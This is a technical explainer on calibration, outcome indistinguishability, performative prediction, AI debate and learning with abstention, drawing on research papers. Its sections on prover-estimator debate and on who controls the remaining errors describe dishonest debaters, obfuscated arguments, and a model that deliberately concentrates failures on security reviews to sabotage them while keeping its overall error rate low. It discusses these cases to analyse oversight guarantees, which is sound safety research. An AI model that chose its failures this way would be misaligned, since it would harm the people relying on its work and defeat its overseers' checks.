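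A second experiment is closer to the lawyer's case. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of participants. But people's guesses still helped predict success among photographs that the model scored similarly. The people saw the whole photograph, which contains more information than the 33 features.

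Alur and colleagues also consider users who follow a model's advice only in some cases. A single predictor can be nearly optimal for all of these users if each one decides when to follow it using a simple rule based on the model's inputs. This result doesn't cover users who decide based on information the model doesn't have.

### Calibrating on the user's own confidence

If the user shares her suspicions, the developer can use them to help define the groups. In the example, the model would then assign 25% confidence to the questions she suspects and 81% to the rest. This would reduce its squared error from 0.21 to 0.16.

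*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studied this remedy for people who combine a model's confidence with their own. Suppose a doctor examines patients and has either low or high confidence that a treatment will help. The model sees only the medical records and gives a probability of either 40% or 60%. The table shows the true chance that treatment helps for each combination of the doctor's confidence and the model's prediction. All four combinations are equally common.

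| Doctor's confidence | Model states 40% | Model states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 75% |
| High | 70% | 45% |

The model is calibrated. When it states 40%, the chance that treatment helps is 10% if the doctor's confidence is low and 70% if it is high, which average to 40%. When it states 60%, the chances are 75% and 45%, which average to 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since treatment helps 57.5% of patients when it is high and 42.5% when it is low. If the doctor should treat whenever the chance exceeds 50%, the best policy treats only the 70% and 75% cases. But a doctor who treats when her confidence is high and the model states 40% would naturally also treat when her confidence is high and the model states 60%, although the chance is then only 45%. If higher confidence from her or the model never makes her less likely to treat, at most 70% of her decisions are right,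 compared with 72.5% under the best policy.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such cases exist. The problem can remain even if the model outputs the true probability given all its inputs. To fix this, they multicalibrate the model on groups defined by the user's confidence. In the example, the model would output the four probabilities in the table, and the doctor could simply treat whenever the probability exceeded 50%.

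The general theorem covers models that are only approximately multicalibrated. If the model is multicalibrated on these groups with tolerance α/2, some rule that respects both confidence levels is close to the best possible. When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that rule falls short of the best by at most 2.5α, or 5 percentage points at α = 0.02. To use this method, users must state their confidence before they see the model's, and the developer needs enough known outcomes at each level of user confidence.

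Combining two confidence estimates without such data is risky. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes an earlier result that no non-trivial fixed rule for combining calibrated estimates is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst predictor.

The evidence from people is encouraging but modest. The experiments in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* used 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, including detecting sarcasm and recognising cities. Advice from a model improved people's predictions on every task. But people with advice beat the model alone only at recognising cities, where the two kinds of confidence conflicted least. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict.

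*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this directly with 703 participants in a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw a model's calibrated probability and could change their guess. In one group, the researchers biased the visible cards so that players' confidence would conflict with the model's probability.

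They measured the conflict as the largest drop in the true chance of the outcome when neither confidence falls. In the doctor's table, that drop is 30 points, from 75% to 45%. In the game, multicalibrating on players' confidence reduced the largest drop from 20 points to 12, and players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence was strong for games in which the player's first guess was already the best one, and weak for the others.

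A strategic user has no reason to reveal what she knows, but the developer can still treat her questions as a group and learn from the outcomes. Online guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes, so they hold even when the user has hidden knowledge. After about 100 known outcomes, the model could lower its confidence on the lawyer's questions to around 25%. It still couldn't distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from the others, and she could start again with a new account.

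### Groups defined by inputs and outcomes

Another approach lets group membership depend on the outcome as well as the input. In the lawyer's selection, right answers are 0.25/0.70 = 0.36 times as common as before, and wrong answers are 0.75/0.30 = 2.5 times as common. Weighting the original 1,000 questions by these ratios reproduces her 25% accuracy, although the ratios don't depend on the wording.

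Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to weightings h(x, y) of this kind. A predictor passes if, for every weighting in the class and every value v it states,

E[ h(x, y) · (y − v) | p(x) = v ] = 0.

They prove that this condition is equivalent to invariance when the weightings represent shifts from a pooled dataset to several environments, such as different customers. A predictor is invariant if each value it outputs means the same thing in every environment, so that no relabelling of its values would reduce its squared error in any of them.

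Suppose two customers send equal numbers of contract questions, and half of the model's answers to each customer cite a case. For the first customer, 95% of the answers with a citation are right, as are 65% of those without. For the second, the figures are 75% and 85%. A model that uses citations to set its confidence would give 85% with a citation and 75% without, the averages over both customers, and both figures would be off by 10 points for each customer. A model that doesn't use citations would give 80% throughout, which is right on average for each customer, but its squared error on the pooled data would be 0.0025 higher. Wu and colleagues describe the general trade-off between accuracy and invariance.

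The method can't produce information that the input lacks. In the trap example, a model that can't tell the questions apart would have to assign 70% confidence for the original mix and 25% for the lawyer's, so no predictor can meet both conditions. The extreme case is h(x, y) = y, where the selector keeps only right answers. A predictor could meet that condition only by knowing every outcome in advance.

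The developer also has to know which shifts to expect. Wu and colleagues estimate the weightings from data labelled by environment or, when those labels are missing, treat examples with large errors as a hidden subpopulation. In predicting income for people in new occupations, their method reduced the typical error from 0.487 with ordinary training to 0.428; a model trained on the target data reached 0.332. On poverty estimates from satellite images, the improvement was well within the margin of error. These tests measured accuracy rather than calibration, and none involved a selector looking for mistakes.

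### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. If a school learns that a student will probably drop out, it may offer help, and the student may then graduate. The lawyer example is different because the lawyer's knowledge doesn't change the right answer to any question.

If g(p) is the chance of the outcome when the forecaster states p, a forecast is self-consistent when g(p) = p. For example, if g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecast of 80% leads to an outcome frequency of 60%, and a forecast of 60% leads to 50%. A forecaster who keeps replacing the forecast with the resulting frequency approaches 40%, which is self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that there is always exactly one self-consistent forecast when, as in this example, any change in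 the forecast produces a proportionally smaller change in the chance of the outcome.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that self-consistent forecasts can exist. For a single probability, one exists whenever g is continuous. The curve starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where g(p) = p.

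If g jumps, there may be no such crossing. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and few infections follow. Otherwise it does nothing and many follow. Any single unconditional forecast is wrong, but it is correct to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. These conditional forecasts work because the forecast affects infections only through the decision on distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables influence which, this condition is necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

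### What the algorithms guarantee

Perdomo's method finds a self-consistent forecast when g is unknown, which the 1954 proofs didn't explain how to do. It runs an online multicalibration algorithm for n rounds on real cases, so that each forecast has its usual effect on the outcome. The finished predictor then uses a rule picked at random from those rounds, as in the most data-efficient batch method. This works even if g jumps, because the online guarantee holds even when outcomes respond to the forecast.

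The guarantee covers weightings c(x, p) that vary continuously with the forecast. For 1,000 weightings and a million rounds, it limits every weighted average error to about 4.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. It assumes forecasts change outcomes but not which inputs arrive, so it doesn't cover users who choose their questions in response to earlier forecasts. Because the weightings are continuous, a forecaster in the Covid-19 example could pass by alternating between 50% and 51%, as in the online game.

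In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) seek a stronger guarantee, that prediction sets remain valid once repeated retraining has settled down. They measure feedback by L, the largest change in the distribution of inputs and outcomes per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative sets in every such setting. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as large at L = 0.9.

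Their impossibility proof compares two worlds. In one, the chance of the outcome is always one point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. In the other, it is one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. Retraining leads to 99% in the first world and 1% in the second, but at any forecast the chances in the two worlds differ by at most two points. A forecaster with too little data to detect this difference has to include both outcomes in the set. For larger samples, the proof uses a smaller gap. The proof is compatible with Perdomo's result, because a forecast of 50% is within a point of the truth in both worlds. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated now without knowing where retraining will lead.

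### Calibrated and harmful

A self-consistent forecast can also be bad. Perdomo gives an example in which the outcome's probability after a forecast of p, written g(p), is p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 50% and p − 0.01 above that. Choosing between 50% and a slightly higher forecast with equal probability passes every continuous test in the limit as the higher forecast approaches 50%. The squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0% would make the outcome occur only 1% of the time, with a squared error of 0.01.

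A forecaster who is paid for accuracy would therefore state 0%, which isn't self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty about events the forecaster can't influence, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast isn't self-consistent, even though a self-consistent one exists.

The harm can be much more serious than a poor score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiation. Suppose 50% of them survive six months with treatment and 30% without, while 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive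 either way.

If the centre used to treat everyone, a model fitted to its records predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% for the rest. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, and survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls to 30%. The model then appears to rank patients better. If the two kinds of tumour are equally common, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 70%.

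The model's calibration gets worse, because it still predicts 50% for patients who now survive 30% of the time. But if the centre refits the model to the new data, the refitted model predicts 30% and 70% and is perfectly calibrated for both kinds of tumour. The centre still withholds treatment, and 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Comparing models on the new data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because, as Perdomo proves, a multicalibrated forecast has nearly the lowest squared error, among a chosen set of alternatives, on the data it helped produce.

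Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed treatment in a way that affected survival, because a change in survival would have made its old predictions wrong. Worse calibration after deployment can therefore be a good sign. If doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients and it works, the original forecasts will look too pessimistic.

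The centre would make better decisions with two forecasts per patient, such as 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without. It can't estimate both from records in which every patient received the same treatment. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) use data from randomly assigned decisions to fit a single predictor that forecasts the outcome under each possible decision. A user can then choose decisions that make outcomes either predictable or favourable, without refitting the predictor. The paper also extends the guarantee to a chosen class of shifts in the inputs, as long as the decisions don't cause those shifts.

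## Selectors with more computing power than the calibration groups

A selector with no more information than the model can still find the model's mistakes by computing more from the same input. For example, a user might run a long calculation on the wording of a question and find a pattern in the model's errors that no group in the calibration class captures. How well calibrated the model's confidence remains on the inputs such a selector chooses depends on how much computing the selector does compared with what is needed to decide group membership.

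### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

In the medical audit that Dwork and colleagues imagine, a board tries to tell real patient outcomes from outcomes drawn at random from a program's own probabilities. Their formal definition replaces the board with a class of tests. A test A looks at an input and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. Write y for the real outcome and ỹ for a simulated one, which equals 1 with probability p(x). The model is outcome indistinguishable with tolerance ε if every test in the class satisfies

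| E[ A(x, y) ] − E[ A(x, ỹ) ] | ≤ ε.

The left side is the test's advantage. For example, suppose a test returns 1 when the question is about law and the answer is right. For the model that assigns 80% to every answer, this test returns 1 on 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5% of questions with real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.80 = 40% with simulated ones. The test's advantage is 0.075, which is also the model's multiaccuracy error on law.

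The two numbers agree because a test can notice the switch only on inputs where its result depends on the outcome. The advantage of any test is the absolute value of

E[ (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) · (y − p(x)) ].

The first bracket is always 1, 0 or −1, so every test defines a weighting of the inputs like those in multiaccuracy. Every group also defines a test. If the tests also take p(x) as input, the weightings can depend on it, and the requirement becomes multicalibration.

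Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 gives indistinguishability with tolerance ε. The reverse requires a stricter tolerance, because their version of multicalibration limits the bias separately at each value the model states reasonably often. To keep that bias below 5 points on groups of at least 10% of inputs, with ten possible values, the proof requires indistinguishability with tolerance 0.05² × 0.1 / 10 = 0.000025. *Defensive Generation* (2026) surveys later papers that extended the equivalence to outcomes with more than two values.

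Suppose a selector's rule picks a share γ of inputs, and the model is overconfident on them by b on average. The test "the rule picks this input and the answer is wrong" then has an advantage of γb. If the model passes that test, b is at most ε/γ, the same form of bound as before. But the class can now contain every computation up to a certain size, so the developer doesn't have to list topics or languages. A selector could then find a sizeable set of inputs on which the model is systematically wrong only if its rule is larger than the tests.

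Only the size of the selector's finished rule matters, however long the selector took to find it. Dwork and colleagues consider an opponent who first queries the model with unlimited computing power, then loses access and keeps only short notes. The earlier queries give the opponent no advantage, because a rule with the notes written into it is still a rule of the same size, which the class already contains.

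### How much more power does a selector need?

The basic construction works like the multicalibration algorithm. It starts with a prediction of 50% everywhere and, whenever some test has an advantage above ε, shifts the probabilities in the direction of that test's weighting. The same squared-error argument limits the number of shifts, to 533 at ε = 0.05. (Finding the right test each time can be very slow, as with any rich group class.)

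The finished model runs a test up to twice for each shift. If each test takes s elementary steps, the model takes about s/ε² steps, however complicated the true probabilities are. But this makes the model larger than any of the tests it is built to pass. That raises the question of whether a model can ever withstand selectors with more computing power than it has.

A model of a fixed size cannot always withstand tests larger than itself. Earlier work showed that, for any given size, there are outcomes that a somewhat larger test can compute but that no model of that size can predict much better than chance. Dwork and Tankala (2025) nevertheless prove, in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, that for any pattern of outcomes there is some model, which they call a supersimulator, that withstands tests far larger than itself.

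One can build such a model by repeating the basic construction. The process starts with a small model and a search for a test it fails, among tests up to, say, the 100th power of the model's size. Using that test to correct the model makes the model much larger, so the next search allows much larger tests. Each correction reduces the squared error by about ε², so the process must stop after about 1/ε² corrections, and the last model passes every test up to the 100th power of its own size. These tests are large enough to contain a copy of the model, so they include rules that use its stated probabilities.

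The earlier counterexamples don't contradict this, because each one targets models of a size chosen in advance. The new theorem guarantees only that some size, which may be enormous, works for a given pattern of outcomes. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with n-bit inputs and ε = 1/10, where the upper limit on the model's size is n to the power 10³⁰⁰. Even such a model could be off by 20 points on half of all inputs, since ε/γ = 0.1/0.5. The theorem shows that a selector with more computing power doesn't automatically succeed, but it doesn't give developers a practical defence. Cryptographic constructions also show that efficient tests can miss inputs on which a model is badly wrong.

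A selector can also use the model's computing power. Suppose it can ask the model related questions before deciding whether to send a candidate question. It could then check a hard calculation by asking for the easier calculations that make it up, which might take the selector far too long to do alone. If each test may ask q such questions, the size of the model in the known construction grows from about s/ε² to s·q^O(1/ε²). Under a plausible conjecture about how long it takes to count fully connected clusters in a network, some exponential growth in 1/ε is unavoidable.

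Anyone who can chat with a language model can ask it related questions. Dwork and colleagues use this result to argue that auditors need at least that much access, since past predictions alone allow much weaker tests.

### Successful selectors as auditors

A selector who keeps finding inputs on which the model does badly must in some sense be predicting the model's errors. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies how well anyone can forecast a model's loss, such as the squared error (y − p(x))², on each input.

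The model's stated probability implies a forecast of its own squared error. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), or 0.16 for a stated probability of 80%. A rival forecaster's advantage is the mean squared error of the model's loss forecasts minus that of the rival's. For the 80% model, the true average loss is 0.25 on legal questions and 0.07 on arithmetic. Both figures differ from 0.16 by 0.09, so a rival who forecasts them has an advantage of 0.09² = 0.0081.

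The loss splits into two parts:

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The model forecasts the first part exactly, so a rival can do better only by predicting something about the second, which contains the model's error y − p. Write f(x) for the rival's forecast and define the weighting

c(x) = (f(x) − p(x)(1 − p(x))) · (1 − 2p(x)).

Gollakota and colleagues prove that the average of c(x) · (y − p(x)) is at least half the rival's advantage in forecasting the model's loss. Anyone who forecasts a model's loss better than the model does has therefore found a multicalibration failure. In this example, c is −0.054 on law and 0.054 on arithmetic, and the average is 0.0081.

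Conversely, if a weighting of this form reveals an average error of β, one can use it to build a loss forecaster with an advantage of at least β². For the law firm, a forecaster that predicts a loss slightly above 0.16 on every legal question is enough.

This makes a successful selector useful to the developer. Its rule marks inputs where the loss is higher than the model's probabilities imply, so the developer can add the rule to the group class and correct the probabilities there. If the rule selects 10% of inputs and the model is off by 20 points on them, the correction reduces the squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The 80% model starts with a squared error of 0.16, so at most 40 such selectors could succeed if the developer corrected the model after each success.

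But the developer needs the rule itself and may see only the inputs that the rule selected. Learning to recognise similar inputs might take more computing power than the developer has. If the developer can run the selector as a subprogram, they don't need to learn its rule, because the corrected model can run the selector on each input before outputting a probability.

#### Loss prediction in practice

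A developer who has no selector to learn from can train a standard regression to predict the model's loss and check whether it is more accurate than p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues tried this on two tabular datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on bank marketing, with six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors' advantage grew with the model's worst calibration error across 13 to 15 subgroups. With a neural network as the loss predictor, they also compared subgroups within each model. The advantage was larger on the worse-calibrated subgroups of poorly calibrated models and negligible on every subgroup of well-calibrated ones. The study didn't include language models or selectors looking for mistakes.

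The method can't detect errors in predictions of 50%. A model that predicts 50% has a squared error of exactly 0.25 whether the outcome is 0 or 1, so nobody can forecast its loss better than the model does, even if every outcome is 1. In the formula, the factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5. Developers can avoid this problem by using several loss functions that miss errors at different probabilities.

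A forecaster that receives only the stated probability can reveal plain miscalibration, and one that also receives the input can reveal multicalibration failures. Some forecasters also receive the model's internal representations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. These could matter when an agent chooses its own inputs, because its choices may depend on patterns in those numbers that are too complex for the developer's groups to compute from the input.

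Some neural networks have a second output that predicts their own loss. The theorem implies that, after training, either the second output adds little or the first output's probabilities can still be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

### Prover-estimator debate

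AI debate, a 2018 proposal for supervising advanced AI, relies on a predictor that can consult the selector. Two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human to judge directly, breaking it into ever smaller claims until a human can check one. Training rewards the system that wins, in the hope that honest answers win most often.

In the original recursive version of debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other chooses which to challenge. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose it claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the subclaims is false. But finding which one would require factoring the number, and no known method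 does that in a reasonable time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims that would settle it.
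3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the change if it went in the predicted direction, and otherwise loses the same amount. The estimator's reward is the opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

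The prover is a selector here. It looks for subclaims where the estimator's probability is wrong, and it must also determine whether that probability is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all hold for the claim to be true, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator can state that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The main claim is then certainly false, although each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Nine times in ten, the subclaim the prover picks is true and the estimate is 10 points too low. Otherwise, the subclaim is false and the estimate is 90 points too high. A prover that can't tell these cases apart gains nothing on average from guessing whether the estimate is too high or too low, since 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

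#### How the estimator keeps up

The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, with tests built from the prover itself. Each test runs the prover a few times to determine which subclaim it would pick and which way it would bet. The correction argument then shows that some estimator's probabilities pass all these tests, so the prover can't, on average, tell those probabilities from the true answers.

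This estimator needs about

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

steps, each of which may consult the prover. Here n is the length of the input, d is the number of times the prover splits a claim, and η limits the extra reward a dishonest prover can earn. The formula doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. This is the sense in which the estimator's computing cost is comparable to the prover's. In the factoring example, the estimator never has to find the factors.

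The factor 2^(3q) comes from listing every combination of subclaims. It is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, which limits the method to a few subclaims at a time. The proof also corrects the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists, but one must still be found through training.

The prover must be fixed before the estimator is constructed, because the tests are built from that prover. If the prover could change its strategy after seeing the estimator, it could run the estimator to search for its mistakes. The estimator would then have to pass larger tests, a still larger prover could run the new estimator, and so on.

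In a Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover moves first, the prover commits to a strategy knowing that the estimator will choose its best reply. Moving first doesn't harm an honest prover that can answer every subclaim, because its strategy works against any estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update during training.

#### Arguments that don't depend on a single weak point

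An honest prover also needs an argument that tolerates small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's truth value flips with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the flips are coordinated.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, an adversary has to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the adversary picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited and the claim is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4.

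An argument with ten necessary steps is much less stable. Suppose all ten steps are true and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator can give the same answer as in the obfuscated case, that exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be false. Its estimate for the conclusion is then zero, which is 100 points too low, but its estimate for each step is only 10 points too low. If each step also has ten necessary parts, the estimator can spread the error so that its estimate for each part is only 1 point too low. After five levels, the error in each estimate is a thousandth of a percentage point.

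Here ρ is 10, the largest possible value for ten subclaims. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round to make up for the shrinking error, but learning from them takes about ρ^d debates for d levels. Five levels would take about 100,000 debates at ρ = 10 and about 1,000 at ρ = 4.

The condition therefore excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step is essential, such as many mathematical proofs, unless the prover can find a more robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts by computer and using debate for the rest. If the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but the estimator can still defeat a false one.

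An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. This caused an error in its main theorem, so the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected condition matches fractional block sensitivity, a known measure from the theory of yes-or-no functions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies this measure further and proposes a new protocol based on it.

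#### The guarantee

If the prover is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a suitable estimator, any prover earns on average at most

(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that the prover can supply, and η = ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover is right on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions at equilibrium.

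The estimator can still need a very large amount of computation. Suppose an argument has five subclaims and three levels, with ρ = 2. (A conclusion that needs any three of five pieces of evidence to be true has this value of ρ.) An honest prover earns at least 1/16. For ε = 0.01, η is 0.000625, and the estimator needs at most about 4 trillion × n steps, ignoring constants. A trained neural network might do well with far fewer, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments.

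### Who controls the remaining errors?

The 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) alignment team raises the concern that a prover that is right on 99% of questions could still be wrong on the ones that matter most. Learning theory typically guarantees success in all but a fraction ε of cases and treats the failures as randomly distributed. For safety, the worst case is a capable model that controls which cases fail.

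Suppose a model handles 100,000 requests, and 100 of them are security reviews of important code. If it failed at random on 1% of requests, it would spoil about one security review. A model that chose its failures could spoil all 100 with an overall error rate of 0.1%.

Indistinguishability doesn't prevent this kind of concentration, because the bound ε/γ is too weak when selections are rare. At a tolerance of 0.01, it gives no protection if security reviews are 0.1% of requests. This is true even if the predictor can withstand more powerful selectors. Limiting the error to 5 percentage points at that selection rate would require a tolerance of 0.00005, which in the basic construction would make the predictor 40,000 times as large as at 0.01.

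Indistinguishability also applies only to the estimated probabilities and doesn't prevent failures. If the model fails every security review, an estimator calibrated on security reviews will give those answers a low probability of being correct. People can then check the work or refuse to use it.

The debate guarantee has a similar gap. At ε = 0.01, the prover may be wrong on up to 5% of questions, and the theorem doesn't restrict which ones. A prover that pursued only debate rewards would have no reason to prefer errors on security reviews, but one with other aims could fail on that 0.1% of questions with little or no penalty, because the allowance η is ten times the reward it would lose.

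The guarantee is also an average over the questions used in training, and the questions in deployment may differ. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether developers can keep the error rate at ε during deployment. Continuing to train on new cases helps, but the resulting guarantees are also averages, so they allow individual errors. *Learning Theory* separately asks how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases.

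One simple idea from the UK AISI agenda is to average over many outputs so that no single response determines the result. If five answers each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, most of them will be wrong on about one question in 100,000. But if the model fails deliberately on certain questions, all five answers can be wrong together, and the error rate stays at 1%.

Combining answers to different subquestions offers some protection, and stability measures how much. Suppose the model is wrong about each study of a drug 1% of the time. Independent errors would almost never overturn a conclusion based on many studies. But a model that coordinates its errors could concentrate them on a few occasions and discredit a quarter of the favourable studies each time. If that is enough to overturn the conclusion (ρ = 4), the model could do so on up to 4% of occasions. If the conclusion instead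 depended on ten steps that all had to be correct, the model could overturn it on up to 10% of occasions.

Human judges create the same problem, since a prover could steer debates towards questions that people reliably get wrong. The UK AISI team suggests assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. A modified debate would check whether an adversary who chose those questions could change the answer, and if so, it would report uncertainty instead of a verdict.

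## Abstaining on inputs that may have been chosen adversarially

The methods described so far assign a probability to every input. For an input unlike anything in the calibration data, there is no basis for choosing one probability over another. Suppose two rules for predicting whether a model's answers are right both fit every answer that a developer has marked. On questions about invented court cases, one rule predicts that the answers will be right and the other that they will be wrong. The developer can't use the marked answers to choose between the rules, and a forecast of 50% would only average the two predictions.

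A model can instead abstain, or decline to predict. A model that always abstains is never wrong, so a useful guarantee has to limit abstentions as well as errors. But no limit on abstentions can hold for every stream of inputs, because an opponent may send only inputs on which the model should abstain. Researchers therefore limit errors on all inputs, including the opponent's, but limit abstentions only on inputs from the original distribution.

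### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first general guarantee of this kind. In their setting, PQ learning, P is the distribution of training inputs and Q is the distribution of test inputs, which may be completely different. Every input has one correct label, yes or no, and some unknown rule from a known class gives all the correct labels. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. With high probability, it must

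- answer wrongly on at most a share ε of inputs from Q
- refuse at most a share ε of inputs from P.

The learner may refuse a larger share of inputs from Q than from P, but the density ratio limits how much larger. If no input is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, the learner refuses at most a share Λε of Q. For the law firm that sends only legal questions, Λ is 2, so the learner refuses its questions at no more than twice the ordinary rate. Invented inputs have no finite density ratio, so the learner may refuse all of them.

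The unlabelled test inputs are essential. An opponent who finds one input that the model gets wrong can send thousands of slightly altered copies. Each copy may look ordinary, so a method that judges inputs one at a time will accept them all. A method can detect the suspicious cluster only by examining the whole batch.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree about the test inputs:

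1. Fit a rule h that gives the correct label for every training input.
2. Among the other rules that fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything not refused.

Suppose each input is a number and the correct label is yes at or above some unknown threshold. The largest training input labelled no is 0.40 and the smallest labelled yes is 0.46, so the threshold lies between them. The learner picks h with a threshold of 0.43 and sets ε to 5%. An opponent guesses that the learner is unsure in this gap and places 30 of the 100 test inputs at 0.44. Two more fall between 0.40 and 0.43.

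A rule with its threshold at 0.46 also fits the training data, but it disagrees with h on the 30 test inputs at 0.44. That is more than 5% of the test inputs, so the learner abstains on every input from 0.43 up to 0.46. Of the remaining rules that fit the training data, the one that disagrees with h most has its threshold just above 0.40 and differs on only two test inputs, so the algorithm stops. Wherever the true threshold is, the learner gets at most 2% of the test inputs wrong.

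It also refuses few ordinary inputs. After 1,000 training inputs, a new ordinary input falls in the gap only if it is the largest input labeled no or the smallest labeled yes among all 1,001. By symmetry, the chance of that is at most 2 in 1,001.

The general proof has the same two parts. The correct rule is itself one of the candidates in step 2, so the algorithm can't stop while h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. The algorithm never refuses a training input, so it rarely refuses new ordinary inputs, which resemble the training inputs. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

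This works even if the opponent sees h before choosing the test inputs, but it requires more data than ordinary learning. The amount depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every combination of labels. For thresholds, d is 1, because no threshold gives yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. With n training inputs and n test inputs, the error rate and the refusal rate are both about √(d/n), and for some classes no learner can do better. Ordinary learning achieves an error rate of d/n. With d = 1 and a million inputs of each kind, the proven upper limits at 95% confidence are 2.2% for the error rate and 1.1% for the refusal rate.

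### Why not simply detect unfamiliar inputs?

A simpler approach is to train a detector to separate test inputs from training inputs, and refuse whatever is clearly a test input. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a case where this fails. The rules are straight lines through the centre of a circle, with yes on one side and no on the other. The training inputs are two opposite points, north and south, while the test inputs also include east and west. The labels of north and south don't determine those of east and west, so the learner should refuse east and west. But a line through the centre always puts opposite points on different sides, so no such line separates east and west from north and south.

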